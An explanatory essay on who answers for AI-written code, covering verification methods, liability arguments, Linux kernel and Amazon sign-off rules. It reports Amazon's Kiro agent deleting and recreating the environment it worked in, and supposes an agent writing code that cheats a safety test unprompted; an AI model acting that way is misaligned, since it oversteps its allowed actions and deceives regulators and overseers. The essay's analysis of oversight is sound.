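# Who answers for code written by AI, and can programming languages make it easier to check?

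## What it means to check a program and to answer for it

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little or no human input. The first appeared in 2024, and by late 2026 agents were drafting a large share of the world's new software. Their spread makes it harder to keep an older way of working, in which one programmer wrote a change, a colleague read it, and the two could usually explain what had happened if the change later did damage. Some teams no longer read what their agents write. This raises the questions of who answers for such software and whether better programming languages or machine-checked proofs could make it easier to check.

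### From request to merged change

An agent is a language model connected to tools that search files, edit them and run commands. A user gives it a request in ordinary language. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual for one widely used agent, divides the job into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, though in practice these phases blend. The model calls a tool, uses the result to choose the next call, and repeats. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an agent asked to add a "like" button to a web page reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands the work back. The loop stops when the model judges the task complete, and that judgment can be wrong.

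On most shared projects, the result then becomes a pull request, a proposed set of changes kept separate from the main code until someone accepts it. Automated tests usually run on it. In code review, a person reads the proposal and accepts it, asks for corrections or rejects it. Accepting it merges the changes into the program that everyone uses.

How much a person does before that point varies widely. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how projects have taken up these tools, describes a range from developers who approve every action to agents that take a bug report and submit a complete pull request. Longer tasks still tend to need human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers six months of work in the company's research organisation, reports that over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

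The broadest count of agents' output comes from *Octoverse* (2026), the yearly report of GitHub, the largest site where programmers store and share code. Agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September 2026, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The true share is probably higher, because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect. Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the figure covers first drafts, not lines of code. It also does not measure quality.

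The share is much larger inside some AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged in May 2026. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The declared share is much smaller in older open-source projects. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 5,682 repositories behind the packages that other software most depends on, and found declared AI involvement in 5.32% of July's changes. Some of that gap must come from people who use AI without declaring it, but nobody knows how much.

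### Three questions that people run together

For most of the history of programming, having a competent person read the code helped settle three questions at once: whether the program was right, whether anyone understood it, and who would answer for any harm it did. When agents write the code, these questions have to be settled separately.

A program is correct if it meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do that is separate from the program itself. Without a specification, a reviewer can describe what the code does but can't judge whether it is correct. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof system Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a specification matters more once AI writes the code, because it defines "correct" independently of the AI.

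A program can work perfectly and still be hard to understand for the people who have to repair it. Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. By mid-2026, many of its staff thought Claude's code was roughly as easy to understand and build on as human code, though not all agreed, and the company was judging its own product. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code that those agents wrote. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in making review look like a problem.

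Chen and Stratton (2026) provide better evidence of the strain in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a study of 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but firms' output of finished software did not rise to match. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

The third question is accountability, the duty to explain what a program did and to bear the consequences. Liability is the part of accountability that a court can enforce, usually by ordering payment. Answering the other two questions doesn't settle either one. A bank whose software loses a customer's savings may owe the money back whether or not any employee understood the code, and a mathematical proof that the software is correct would not repay the customer. Still, a person asked to take responsibility for a program will want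 some reason to believe it works, and the available reasons differ in what they cover and how much reading they require.

### One small function, checked five ways

Take a function (a named piece of a program that does one job) that moves money between two bank accounts:

```
transfer(source, target, amount):
    a = balance of source
    b = balance of target
    if a is less than amount: refuse and stop
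    set balance of source to a - amount
    set balance of target to b + amount
```

It looks right, and it has two serious faults.

**Reading.** A reviewer with some experience of payments will probably ask what happens when the amount is negative. Suppose the source holds 100, the target holds 80 and the amount is −50. The check passes, because 100 is not less than −50. The source then rises to 150 and the target falls to 30, so the caller has taken 50 from somebody else's account.

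The other fault is harder to see because each line makes sense on its own. If the source and target are the same account, which holds 100, and the amount is 30, the function sets the balance to 70 and then overwrites it with 130, so the bank has created 30 out of nothing. Even alert reviewers miss faults like this. Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used security library that exposed the private communications of millions of users, survived two years of code review, as de Moura notes. One advantage of reading is that a reader can notice requirements nobody thought to write down, such as that the bank meant to hold large transfers for approval. But the reader has to go through all of the code, and often the code around it too. According to GitHub figures that Rojas reports, about 87% of the pull requests that agents start change more than one file, compared with 79% of the others.

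**Tests.** A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with what the tester expected. If a test starts with 100 and 80, moves 30, and expects 70 and 110, the function passes. It would pass a thousand such tests, because both faults appear only with inputs that nobody chose.

Fuzzing covers more cases by running the program on very many machine-generated inputs to see whether it crashes. This function doesn't crash but produces wrong balances, so the tester has to add a rule for the machine to check after each run, such as that the total amount of money in the bank has not changed. Programmers call this property-based testing. The rule exposes the self-transfer bug only on runs that pick the same account twice, which is about one in ten if the bank has ten accounts and one in a million if it has a million. It never exposes the negative-amount bug, because changing the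 balances from 100 and 80 to 150 and 30 leaves the total at 180.

Tests take little effort and find many bugs, and a person who relies on them can read the tests and rules instead of the function. This works less well if the same agent wrote both the tests and the code. De Moura observes that testing finds nothing when the two share a wrong assumption.

A **type** is a label that specifies what kind of value can go in a given place. In many languages, the compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, rejects any program that puts an account where an amount belongs. A programmer can also define a type called "positive amount", whose values can be created only through a check that rejects zero and negative numbers. If `transfer` accepts only that type, it cannot be given a negative amount.

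Strong type systems of this kind rule out whole classes of errors before the program runs. In *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026), the programmer Mark Seemann gives the examples of code that uses a missing value as if it were there and, under strict settings, code that fails to handle one of the possible cases. Seemann also points out that no language protects against a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted, and so rejects a joke among users of Haskell, a language with a strict type system, that a program which compiles probably works. Ordinary types would not catch the self-transfer either, because both arguments are valid accounts. A reviewer can see from the types what may go into a function and what may come out, but has to read the body to learn what happens in between.

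**A contract checked by a solver.** A contract is a specification attached to one function, setting out what must hold before it runs and what will hold after. For the transfer it might be:

```
before:
    amount > 0
after, if the old balance of source was at least amount:
    new balance of source = old balance of source - amount
    new balance of target = old balance of target + amount
    every other balance is unchanged
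after, otherwise:
    no balance has changed
```

A verification tool combines the contract and the code into logical formulas that describe failure. One formula is true when the amount is above zero and the source holds at least that amount, but its new balance differs from its old balance minus the amount. The tool passes the formula to a solver, a program that tries to find values that make it true or prove that none exist. Here the solver returns a counterexample in which the source and target are the same account, the balance is 100, and the amount is 30. The new balance is then 130, but the contract requires 70.

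Somebody now has to decide what a transfer from an account to itself should do. Suppose the engineer adds a line to the "before" part requiring the source and target to differ. Then no values make any of the failure formulas true, and the result holds for every pair of accounts and every amount that the "before" part allows, whereas a test covers only the inputs it runs. But wherever other code calls `transfer`, the tool must show that the amount is positive and the accounts are different.

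A person can then read the contract without reading the body. But a solver may run out of time on harder formulas, and de Moura complains that proofs relying on solvers often break after a software update or a harmless rewording of the specification, though he has a stake in that comparison as the creator of a rival approach. Anything absent from the contract also goes unchecked, and the contract itself can be wrong. For example, a function that did nothing would satisfy a contract that required only an unchanged total.

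**A full proof.** Checking a contract with a solver is a form of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the proof covers. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write a proof step by step and the assistant checks each step, so the proof can cover statements that solvers often cannot settle unaided. For the bank, such a statement might be that no series of valid transfers, however long, changes the total or leaves an account below zero. The proof starts from a bank with no negative balances. A transfer takes an amount from one account and adds the same amount to another, so the total stays the same, and the check on the source account keeps its balance at zero or above. If the statement holds after any given number of transfers, it therefore holds after one more, so it holds after any number of them.

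Nobody has to read that proof or trust whoever wrote it. De Moura explains that a small program called the kernel checks every step, and that its few thousand lines are short enough for people to audit completely. The kernel is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof's conclusion to hold. The trusted base usually also includes the compiler and the model of the machine, meaning the proof's assumptions about how the computer behaves.

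Those assumptions can hide many problems. The proof above treats transfers as happening one at a time, but real banks process many at once. Two transfers of 80 from an account holding 100 might both read the balance before either writes to it. Both would pass the check and set the balance to 20, so 160 would leave an account that held 100. The proof is still valid, but it describes a simpler bank than the real one. A power cut between the last two lines of the function would instead make money vanish. Engineers can include simultaneous transfers and power cuts in the model, but this makes the specification longer and the proof harder. A person must still read the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and the list of assumptions.

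### Something smaller to read

If people cannot read all the code that agents write, they could instead read a shorter statement of what the code must do. This saves reading when a short statement covers a long program, unlike the transfer function, whose contract is longer than its code. For example, a sorting program must return the same items it received, in sorted order, and that requirement stays the same length whether the program has ten lines or several thousand lines optimized for speed. When no such statement comes to mind, de Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct, treating it as the specification, and having the AI prove that its fast version always gives the same results.

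Much everyday software has no specification as simple as the one for sorting. A precise statement of the rules of an insurance policy or a payroll system may be nearly as long as the program itself. A person who reads only that statement relies on a solver, a kernel or a set of tests to check that the program meets it. Whether that is enough for someone to vouch for the program depends partly on what people mean by answering for it.

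## The argument that a person must answer for agent-written software

The person who must answer for a software failure, or who is liable for it, did not always cause it. If a coding agent writes the faulty transfer function, its code causes the loss, and whoever requested the code and whoever let the change through also contribute. But the head of payments may have to explain the loss to customers and a regulator without ever having touched the code, and the bank may be liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and so overlook other useful aspects of responsibility, such as the duty to answer for what happened.

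Mark Seemann's argument concerns who will answer and who will be liable. The ploeh blog's *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?*, which Seemann published in March 2026, is a warning to programmers who let agents write important software unsupervised. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. If software loses enough money, or injures or kills people, somebody will have to answer for it.
2. Nobody can hold a language model to account.
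3. The company that made the model will say it never meant anyone to use it without human supervision.
4. Managers will say that they paid the developer to handle the technical side.
5. The hunt for a scapegoat usually ends with people at the bottom of the organisation.
6. So the developer who let the agent write the software will answer for it, possibly in prison.

The argument is a prediction about who will be blamed, and Seemann later wrote that whether that outcome is fair is irrelevant. It works by elimination, so it fails if one of the eliminated parties is held responsible after all or if it overlooks someone, and it never rules out the developer's employer.

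### Does somebody always answer?

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were eroding accountability, nearly the opposite of Seemann's opening premise. She described four barriers to accountability, which she and her colleagues restated for machine learning (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). The first is the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to a result, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible. Agents make this worse, since the people who trained the model, built the tool around it, wrote the request and approved the change may work for three companies. The second barrier is that developers can dismiss bugs as unavoidable, and the third is that people can blame the computer as if it were a moral actor. The fourth is ownership without liability, where a company profits from software while refusing to pay for the harm it does.

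Seemann is probably right about disasters, where public pressure is strong, but less so about everyday harm. If a program miscalculates a discount, the seller may fix it and apologise, and nobody looks for a culprit. Even a very expensive failure may have only internal consequences. Seemann's example is the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft whose loss wasted $327.6 million without anyone breaking a law. In such a case, the scapegoat can at worst be dismissed.

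It is hard to dispute that an agent can't fully answer for the software it writes. It can explain what it did, but it can't be fined or imprisoned. This only shows that either a person or an organisation must answer for the software, since courts can fine organisations too.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies will disclaim responsibility, though it comes from companies that sell app builders, not from the makers of the models. App builders let people with no programming skills describe an app and have an AI build it. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the security company Red Access found about 5,000 publicly accessible items built with such tools that contained sensitive corporate data. Replit's chief executive replied that users choose whether their apps are public and that public apps are supposed to be accessible. Base44 said the owners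 of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. A disclaimer does not determine a company's legal liability, because some laws impose strict liability, which makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not at fault.

### Why blame lands on the nearest person

There is better evidence that blame tends to pass down to the person closest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied how the press and official inquiries assigned blame after accidents in automated systems. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

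In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot could not work without them, so control passed to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The angle then became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. American news coverage led with the pilots' failure to understand what was happening, although Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on other planes.

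Elish traces this partly to the rules. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot is left to blame. For decades, US regulations have also made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even as computers took over most of the flying.

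A coding agent sold on the condition that a person supervises it could produce the same result. Suppose an agent changes 4,000 lines across 30 files, and an engineer with only an hour to review the change approves it. If the change causes a failure, the vendor can point out that the agent worked as described and that a human accepted its output. This is true even though the engineer had almost no chance of finding the fault and had only formal power to stop the change.

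The operator does not always get the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, is one of Seemann's examples of a serious software error. Elish treats it as a counterexample, because the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer and the press blamed the computer, not the technicians who ran it. The technicians had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong, and months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of it. A developer who uses a coding agent is in both positions, operating the agent and working for the company that makes the resulting software. Elish studied public perceptions of blame, not court judgments, so these cases can't show who would be legally liable.

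### The Volkswagen engineer

Seemann cites the case of James Liang, an engineer in Volkswagen's diesel development department, as evidence that a programmer could go to prison. Liang's colleagues had found that a new generation of engines could not meet tightening US emission standards. He then helped develop software that detected official tests and adjusted emissions to legal levels, as Courthouse News reported. Liang pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act. In August 2017 a federal judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison for his part in what the Department of Justice described as a nearly ten-year conspiracy.

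The judge also imposed a $200,000 fine. Prosecutors, with whom Liang had cooperated, had asked for at most three years in prison and a $20,000 fine, according to DW's *Detroit court* (2017). Amwal Al Ghad's *Volkswagen engineer sentenced to 40-month prison term in diesel case* reports that the judge hoped to deter others in the industry from similar schemes to deceive regulators and consumers.

So a court may well imprison an engineer for work done as an employee. But the case is poor evidence of how courts would treat unintentional bugs, because Volkswagen's software did what its makers wanted and Liang's crime was agreeing to deceive. A developer who approves an agent's code without noticing a fault has not agreed to deceive anyone. That developer might still face a claim for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, but such claims rest on different evidence and usually end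 in compensation rather than prison.

The comparison is closer if the developer acts knowingly. An engineer who discovers that an agent's code cheats on a safety test and ships it anyway is doing much what Liang did, and so is one who tells a regulator that somebody reviewed the code when nobody had. But if a manager asks an agent to get an engine through the test, and the agent writes the cheating routine without being told to cheat, perhaps no person knew about it. Prosecutors would then have to show that somebody deliberately avoided finding out, a difficulty the Volkswagen prosecutors did not face. Not reading the code could therefore make a conviction like Liang's harder to obtain, which is closer to Nissenbaum's worry than to Seemann's.

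Liang had to answer alongside a former executive and two companies, which one would not expect if managers and companies reliably escaped. According to Gardner Business Media's *Convicted VW Diesel Engineer Gets 40 Months in U.S. Prison*, he was the first of eight indicted people to be sentenced, and the former executive, Oliver Schmidt, had pleaded guilty to similar charges earlier that month. The Department of Justice also prosecuted Volkswagen itself, and it later recorded that IAV, a supplier, had pleaded guilty in December 2018 to taking part in the conspiracy.

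Elish describes a fatal crash that better matches an honest mistake. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic braking installed by the manufacturer. Video showed the safety driver glancing down before the impact. The local police chief suspected that Uber would not be at fault but did not rule out charges against the driver. A person who supervises an automated system can therefore face prosecution without deceiving anyone.

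### What changed in October

In a March post, Seemann refused to use unsupervised agents for anything important, arguing that someone who has not looked at the code can't know that it works, and that having models test it does not solve the problem. By October, Seemann's view had changed. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) responds to Robert C. Martin, a well-known author on programming who had stopped reading the code that agents wrote. Seemann first asked how anyone could then know the code was correct, but a moment later thought that reading code had never guaranteed its correctness.

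Tests don't guarantee it either, since programmers forget to write some. Seemann now sees no inherent barrier to models doing all the programming and checking. People could judge this process as they judge self-driving cars, by whether it does better than humans. Seemann does not claim that agents have reached that point.

Even if AI-written code that nobody reads turns out to have fewer defects than code that people wrote and reviewed, some serious errors would still reach users. Seemann imagines a developer telling a judge that the model wrote the bug. The judge replies that the developer signed off on the release, and that a court can't send a model to prison but can sentence the developer. The scene is incomplete, because approving a release that contains an honest bug is not in itself a crime. But the October argument is stronger than the March one, because it no longer depends on whether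 reading code catches defects.

The argument may even understate the risk to the individual. If a developer approves 100 releases a year and one release in 1,000 has a serious defect, the developer will approve a seriously defective release once every ten years on average. If agents halve the defect rate to one in 2,000 but the developer now approves 500 releases a year, that rises to once every four years. The developer could then be blamed two and a half times as often, even though each release is safer.

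Seemann expects people to take the risk anyway. He compares this to Denmark, where the traffic authority approved Tesla's self-driving system in June 2026 on the condition that the human at the wheel remains ultimately responsible. That driver is in a very similar position to Elish's pilots.

### Disputed blame at Lovable

A data exposure at Lovable, a Swedish company that sells an app builder, shows how blame can shift when no one has died and no court is involved. In April 2026 an anonymous user posted on X that anyone with a free account could read other customers' conversations with Lovable's AI. *Lovable denies mass data breach* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026) reported that screenshots appeared to confirm this. The user also claimed access to source code and database credentials, according to The Stack. *Lovable's 48-Day Exposure and the 6.6 Billion Dollar BOLA Vulnerability* (Wondrasek, 2026)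 explains that Lovable's server checked whether visitors had logged in but not whether they owned the project they requested, so a user could reach someone else's project by putting its identifier in the request.

Lovable at first denied suffering a data breach. It said that its documentation had not made clear what "public" meant, and that showing the code of public projects was intentional. Later that day it apologised and gave a fuller account. Lovable had originally treated a public project like one on GitHub, with its code and chat open to everyone. Many users thought "public" covered only the finished app, which the company now called reasonable. In December 2025 it made projects private by default. It also blocked access to the chats of existing public projects, but in February 2026 it accidentally reopened them while reorganising its permissions. People reported the problem through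 HackerOne, a company that handles reports of security flaws, but its staff closed the reports because they thought the behaviour was intended.

Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, then wrote that the missed reports were not HackerOne's fault and added, "I take accountability". Lovable later explained, in a write-up quoted by Wondrasek, that HackerOne had been working from outdated documentation that Lovable had supplied. Some facts remain in dispute. The anonymous user said that Lovable had protected new projects but never fixed the older ones, whereas the company said it had accidentally reversed a fix that covered all projects.

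None of these statements blamed an individual engineer, and Osika, who ran the company, accepted the blame without a court finding anyone liable. Both facts count against Seemann's prediction, but only slightly, because an apology has far lighter consequences than a court judgment. Lovable's statements also don't mention whether an agent wrote the February change, so the episode isn't evidence about the quality of AI-written code.

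A second dispute, in November, did concern code that Lovable's AI had generated. Crissy Field, a security company in Hamburg, examined 34,545 Lovable projects that store data in Supabase, a database service. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that 24,664 of the projects sent database records to visitors who had not logged in, and that in 7,403 projects those records included email addresses. Some of the addresses were public contacts or test data, and Crissy Field has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells security checks. But it also found more than 1,000 records with passport numbers. The faults were in the apps, not in Lovable's own systems. Lovable called it an industry-wide problem, and its documentation makes users responsible for ensuring their apps are secure enough for their purpose.

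By Seemann's reasoning, the customers who published those apps will answer for them. Many customers presumably chose Lovable because they can't program, and the head of Red Access told Axios that it wasn't feasible to teach the whole world about security. How fair it is to blame a customer depends on what the tool let them see. Replit's reply is reasonable for someone who knowingly made an app public. It is much less reasonable for someone whose app had a login page but lacked an access rule in a database they had never opened.

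### Moving the duty, or making it bearable

Seemann argues with good reason that a developer can't pass the blame to a model, but Elish's cases suggest that the developer may get more than a fair share of it. One reply is to hold the organisation responsible. A company decides how many engineers review agents' work, how long they get and whether anyone reads the code. It also takes the profits, and it can insure against damages that would ruin an employee.

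Elish's account of Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where part of a reactor core melted in 1979, supports this reply. Early coverage blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the core. But punishing them would not have fixed two other problems. Managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters, and the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in the steam generator.

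If the duty falls on the organisation, a company can pay a fine without any of its employees working differently. When many people are involved, each can easily assume that somebody else checked. A company that compensates its customers can also still sack the developer, so the individual may end up as the scapegoat anyway.

The other reply keeps a named person but gives them real power to refuse. A person can have a formal veto but be unable to use it in practice. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes Patriot missile operators who had ten seconds to overrule the computer, too little training, and displays that were confusing and often incorrect. To have real power over a software release, a person would need enough time, a clear explanation of what the change does, the skill to judge it, and the authority to block it without harming their career.

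Careful review is expensive. Chen and Stratton found that reviews were already taking longer at firms that had adopted agents, and every hour a reviewer spends reading reduces what the firm gains from the agents. Reviewers may also lose skill, as pilots do when automation takes over the flying. Making the company pay for failures would at least give it a reason to bear these costs. The company could also reduce them by giving the reviewer something shorter than the code to judge, such as a contract that a solver has checked, as long as the reviewer understands the contract and can refuse the release if it is wrong.

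## Sign-off rules at the Linux kernel and Amazon

In a sign-off, a named person states on record that they take responsibility for a code change. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and most of the world's servers, have used sign-offs for two decades. Amazon reportedly began requiring something similar for AI-assisted changes in March 2026, after a run of outages. The kernel mainly requires the person who submits the code to sign, while Amazon requires a more senior colleague to do so, so the signers differ in how easily they can refuse.

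### What a kernel signature certifies

People propose changes to the kernel by emailing patches, each of which contains one change and a message explaining it. A patch goes to a maintainer, the developer in charge of that part of the kernel. If the maintainer accepts it, it moves up towards Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still decides what goes into each release. The message must include a line like this:

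```
Signed-off-by: Ana Silva <ana@example.org>
```

By adding the line, Silva agrees to a short text that the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* reproduces. She certifies that at least one of these statements is true:

- She created the patch, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence.
- The patch builds on earlier work, and to the best of her knowledge the licence of that work lets her submit it.
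- Somebody who certified the same things gave her the patch, and she has not modified it.

She also accepts that her contribution and her sign-off will stay on the public record.

All of this concerns Silva's right to submit the code. She could truthfully sign the faulty transfer function if she had written it herself, but not a flawless one that she had copied from a former employer without permission.

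Other lines in the message record what people think of the code. The patch that Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, sent round for comment has sign-offs that trace its path, first from its author, Christian Brauner, and then from Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and was passing it on. Three other developers had added "Reviewed-by" lines to show that they had examined it.

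Even this narrow certificate is harder to give for an agent's work. If the agent wrote the whole patch, it is debatable whether the submitter created any of it. The submitter also can't search the model's training data for code the patch might resemble. The words "to the best of my knowledge" help an honest signer, but they also let someone who knows very little sign.

A second legal worry is that AI-written code could make the kernel's licence, the GPL, harder to enforce. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified kernel to share the source code. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) points to US Copyright Office guidance that people can claim copyright only in their own contributions to a partly AI-generated work. It concludes that if nobody can tell which parts AI wrote, nobody will be able to enforce the GPL. That seems too strong, because people wrote most of the kernel before coding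 agents existed. The problem could still matter for new parts of the kernel, though LPAR concedes that the courts have not settled the law.

### What the submitter must do

The central rule in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* is that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human submitter has to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". A companion document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, says submitters are expected "to understand and to be able to defend everything you submit", and should not submit a change if they can't.

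Correctness therefore depends on these duties, not on the certificate. The record doesn't show whether the submitter carried them out, because the sign-off line is the same however carefully they studied the code.

"Full responsibility" makes the signer accountable to the other developers, who can demand an explanation and a repair, and may stop trusting that person's patches. A volunteer who signs a bad patch doesn't promise to pay for the damage, and the GPL disclaims any warranty.

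The rules on using AI to find bugs are more demanding. The assistant must try to build a reproducer, a small program or set of steps that makes the bug appear. It must then write and test a fix, and disclose what it could not build or test. It must never send anything itself. The document says that maintainers "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports". Running a reproducer takes a maintainer far less time than following a long argument that a bug exists, so this rule moves work from the maintainer to the person using the assistant.

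### How the disclosure tag failed

Until October 2026 the kernel's developers also wanted AI help labelled in the permanent record. The policy's early 2026 wording required contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and the model version. Brauner's July patch shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), on the grounds that naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags before applying patches.

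Others wanted to remove the attribution requirement entirely. In the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), the developer Jeff Layton argued that the attribution data was flawed and that nobody had made clear why the project was collecting it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected that the tag was already useful for many patches in the areas he looked after.

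LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, found the tag on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle, or about 10%, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use* (2026). But one maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors left the tag off because they had never read the rule, and others because they feared a backlash.

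Because so many people did not comply, reviewers could infer very little from a missing tag. If AI had helped with half of the changes, which is a more cautious guess than Airlie's, about 7,400 of the 16,649 untagged changes (more than two in five) would have involved AI. A reviewer who gave extra scrutiny only to tagged patches would have missed most of the AI-assisted code and penalised the people who had disclosed using AI.

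At a meeting in Prague on 8 October, about 30 leading kernel developers agreed to drop the tag. Corbet had told them to either enforce the requirement or abandon it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that when Laurent Pinchart argued afterwards that the project still needed to set clear expectations about AI, Torvalds sarcastically suggested banning compilers as well. Torvalds cared about whether developers understood their code. By that point Kroah-Hartman also supported removing the tag, and by early November the published policy no longer included it.

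Under the guidelines on tool-generated content, contributors should still disclose which tools they used, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result. If a short set of prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts. People at the meeting suggested putting this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Some headlines, such as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), went too far in reporting the end of disclosure.

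Reviewers see a cover letter when the information is most useful, and it has room for more than a one-word tag. But it doesn't normally become part of the code's history. LPAR complains that when terrible defects turn up, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI introduced them. Losing that record makes it harder to study the quality of AI-written code, though the loss is smaller than it sounds because the tag had missed so much of that code.

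### Projects that chose differently

Some projects refuse AI-generated code. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* named two in April 2026: Gentoo, an operating system built on Linux, and NetBSD, a separate operating system. Gentoo's council adopted its ban in 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. A ban saves maintainers from arguing about the merits of each patch, but it depends on contributors' honesty, as the tag did. It also covers only contributions to Gentoo itself. Gentoo distributes the Linux kernel, so its users still run AI-assisted code. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, has a policy closer to the kernel's. It allows any tool but requires "a human in the loop", which means contributors must read and review everything the model wrote before asking anyone else to, and must be able to answer questions about it. The contributor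 is always the author and "fully accountable". Contributors must also say which tool they used, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code*, so LLVM kept a form of the disclosure that the kernel's developers found they couldn't enforce. LLVM adopted the policy to protect reviewers' time after a rise in "nuisance contributions" during 2025, as LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains.

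### What happened at Amazon

Amazon's rule is harder to establish than the Linux kernel's because outsiders know about it largely from press reports on internal messages, and Amazon disputed parts of those reports.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud division in December 2025. Engineers had let the agent make changes, and it decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed human error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It said the interruption affected a single service in one region, and that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

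The newspaper's second report, in March, concerned the retail business, whose website and app had recently failed for several hours. An internal note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors behind a "trend of incidents". Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under discussion had involved AI tools, and that none had involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. Business Insider also reported that Amazon had begun a 90-day period of tighter controls on its most important retail systems, with two people reviewing each change.

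If Amazon's account is right, senior sign-off on AI-written code would not have prevented these incidents. In the December case, the agent acted directly on a running system instead of proposing a change for someone to approve, so a better remedy was to limit what it had permission to delete. The engineer who trusted the outdated page needed better information, and a senior colleague might have caught the mistake only if they happened to know the page was wrong.

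Another weakness of requiring extra approval only for AI-assisted changes, as the kernel's experience shows, is that an engineer in a hurry can avoid it by not mentioning the AI. Amazon can notice this more easily than the kernel's developers can, because it can log which tools its employees use. But once engineers use AI for nearly everything, the rule covers nearly every change and no longer helps senior engineers tell which ones deserve their attention. A one-line change to the checkout page can be riskier than a thousand AI-generated lines of code for an internal report. The damage a change could do would therefore be a better basis for requiring extra approval, as it was in the reported controls on critical systems.

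### Can the signer refuse?

Kernel contributors can easily refuse to sign off on a patch by not sending it. The project sets no deadline, although an employer may. Contributors also choose their task, so they have had the chance to learn the code around it.

Maintainers may also reject an AI-generated patch outright, ask for more tests, or make the submitter explain how the code works. They may reject a patch without detailed review if its submitter can't defend it. Kroah-Hartman used this authority in August to rule out AI-assisted patches in "staging", an area for drivers that are not yet up to the kernel's standards and where many newcomers start. He made an exception for security fixes that the submitter had proved on the actual hardware.

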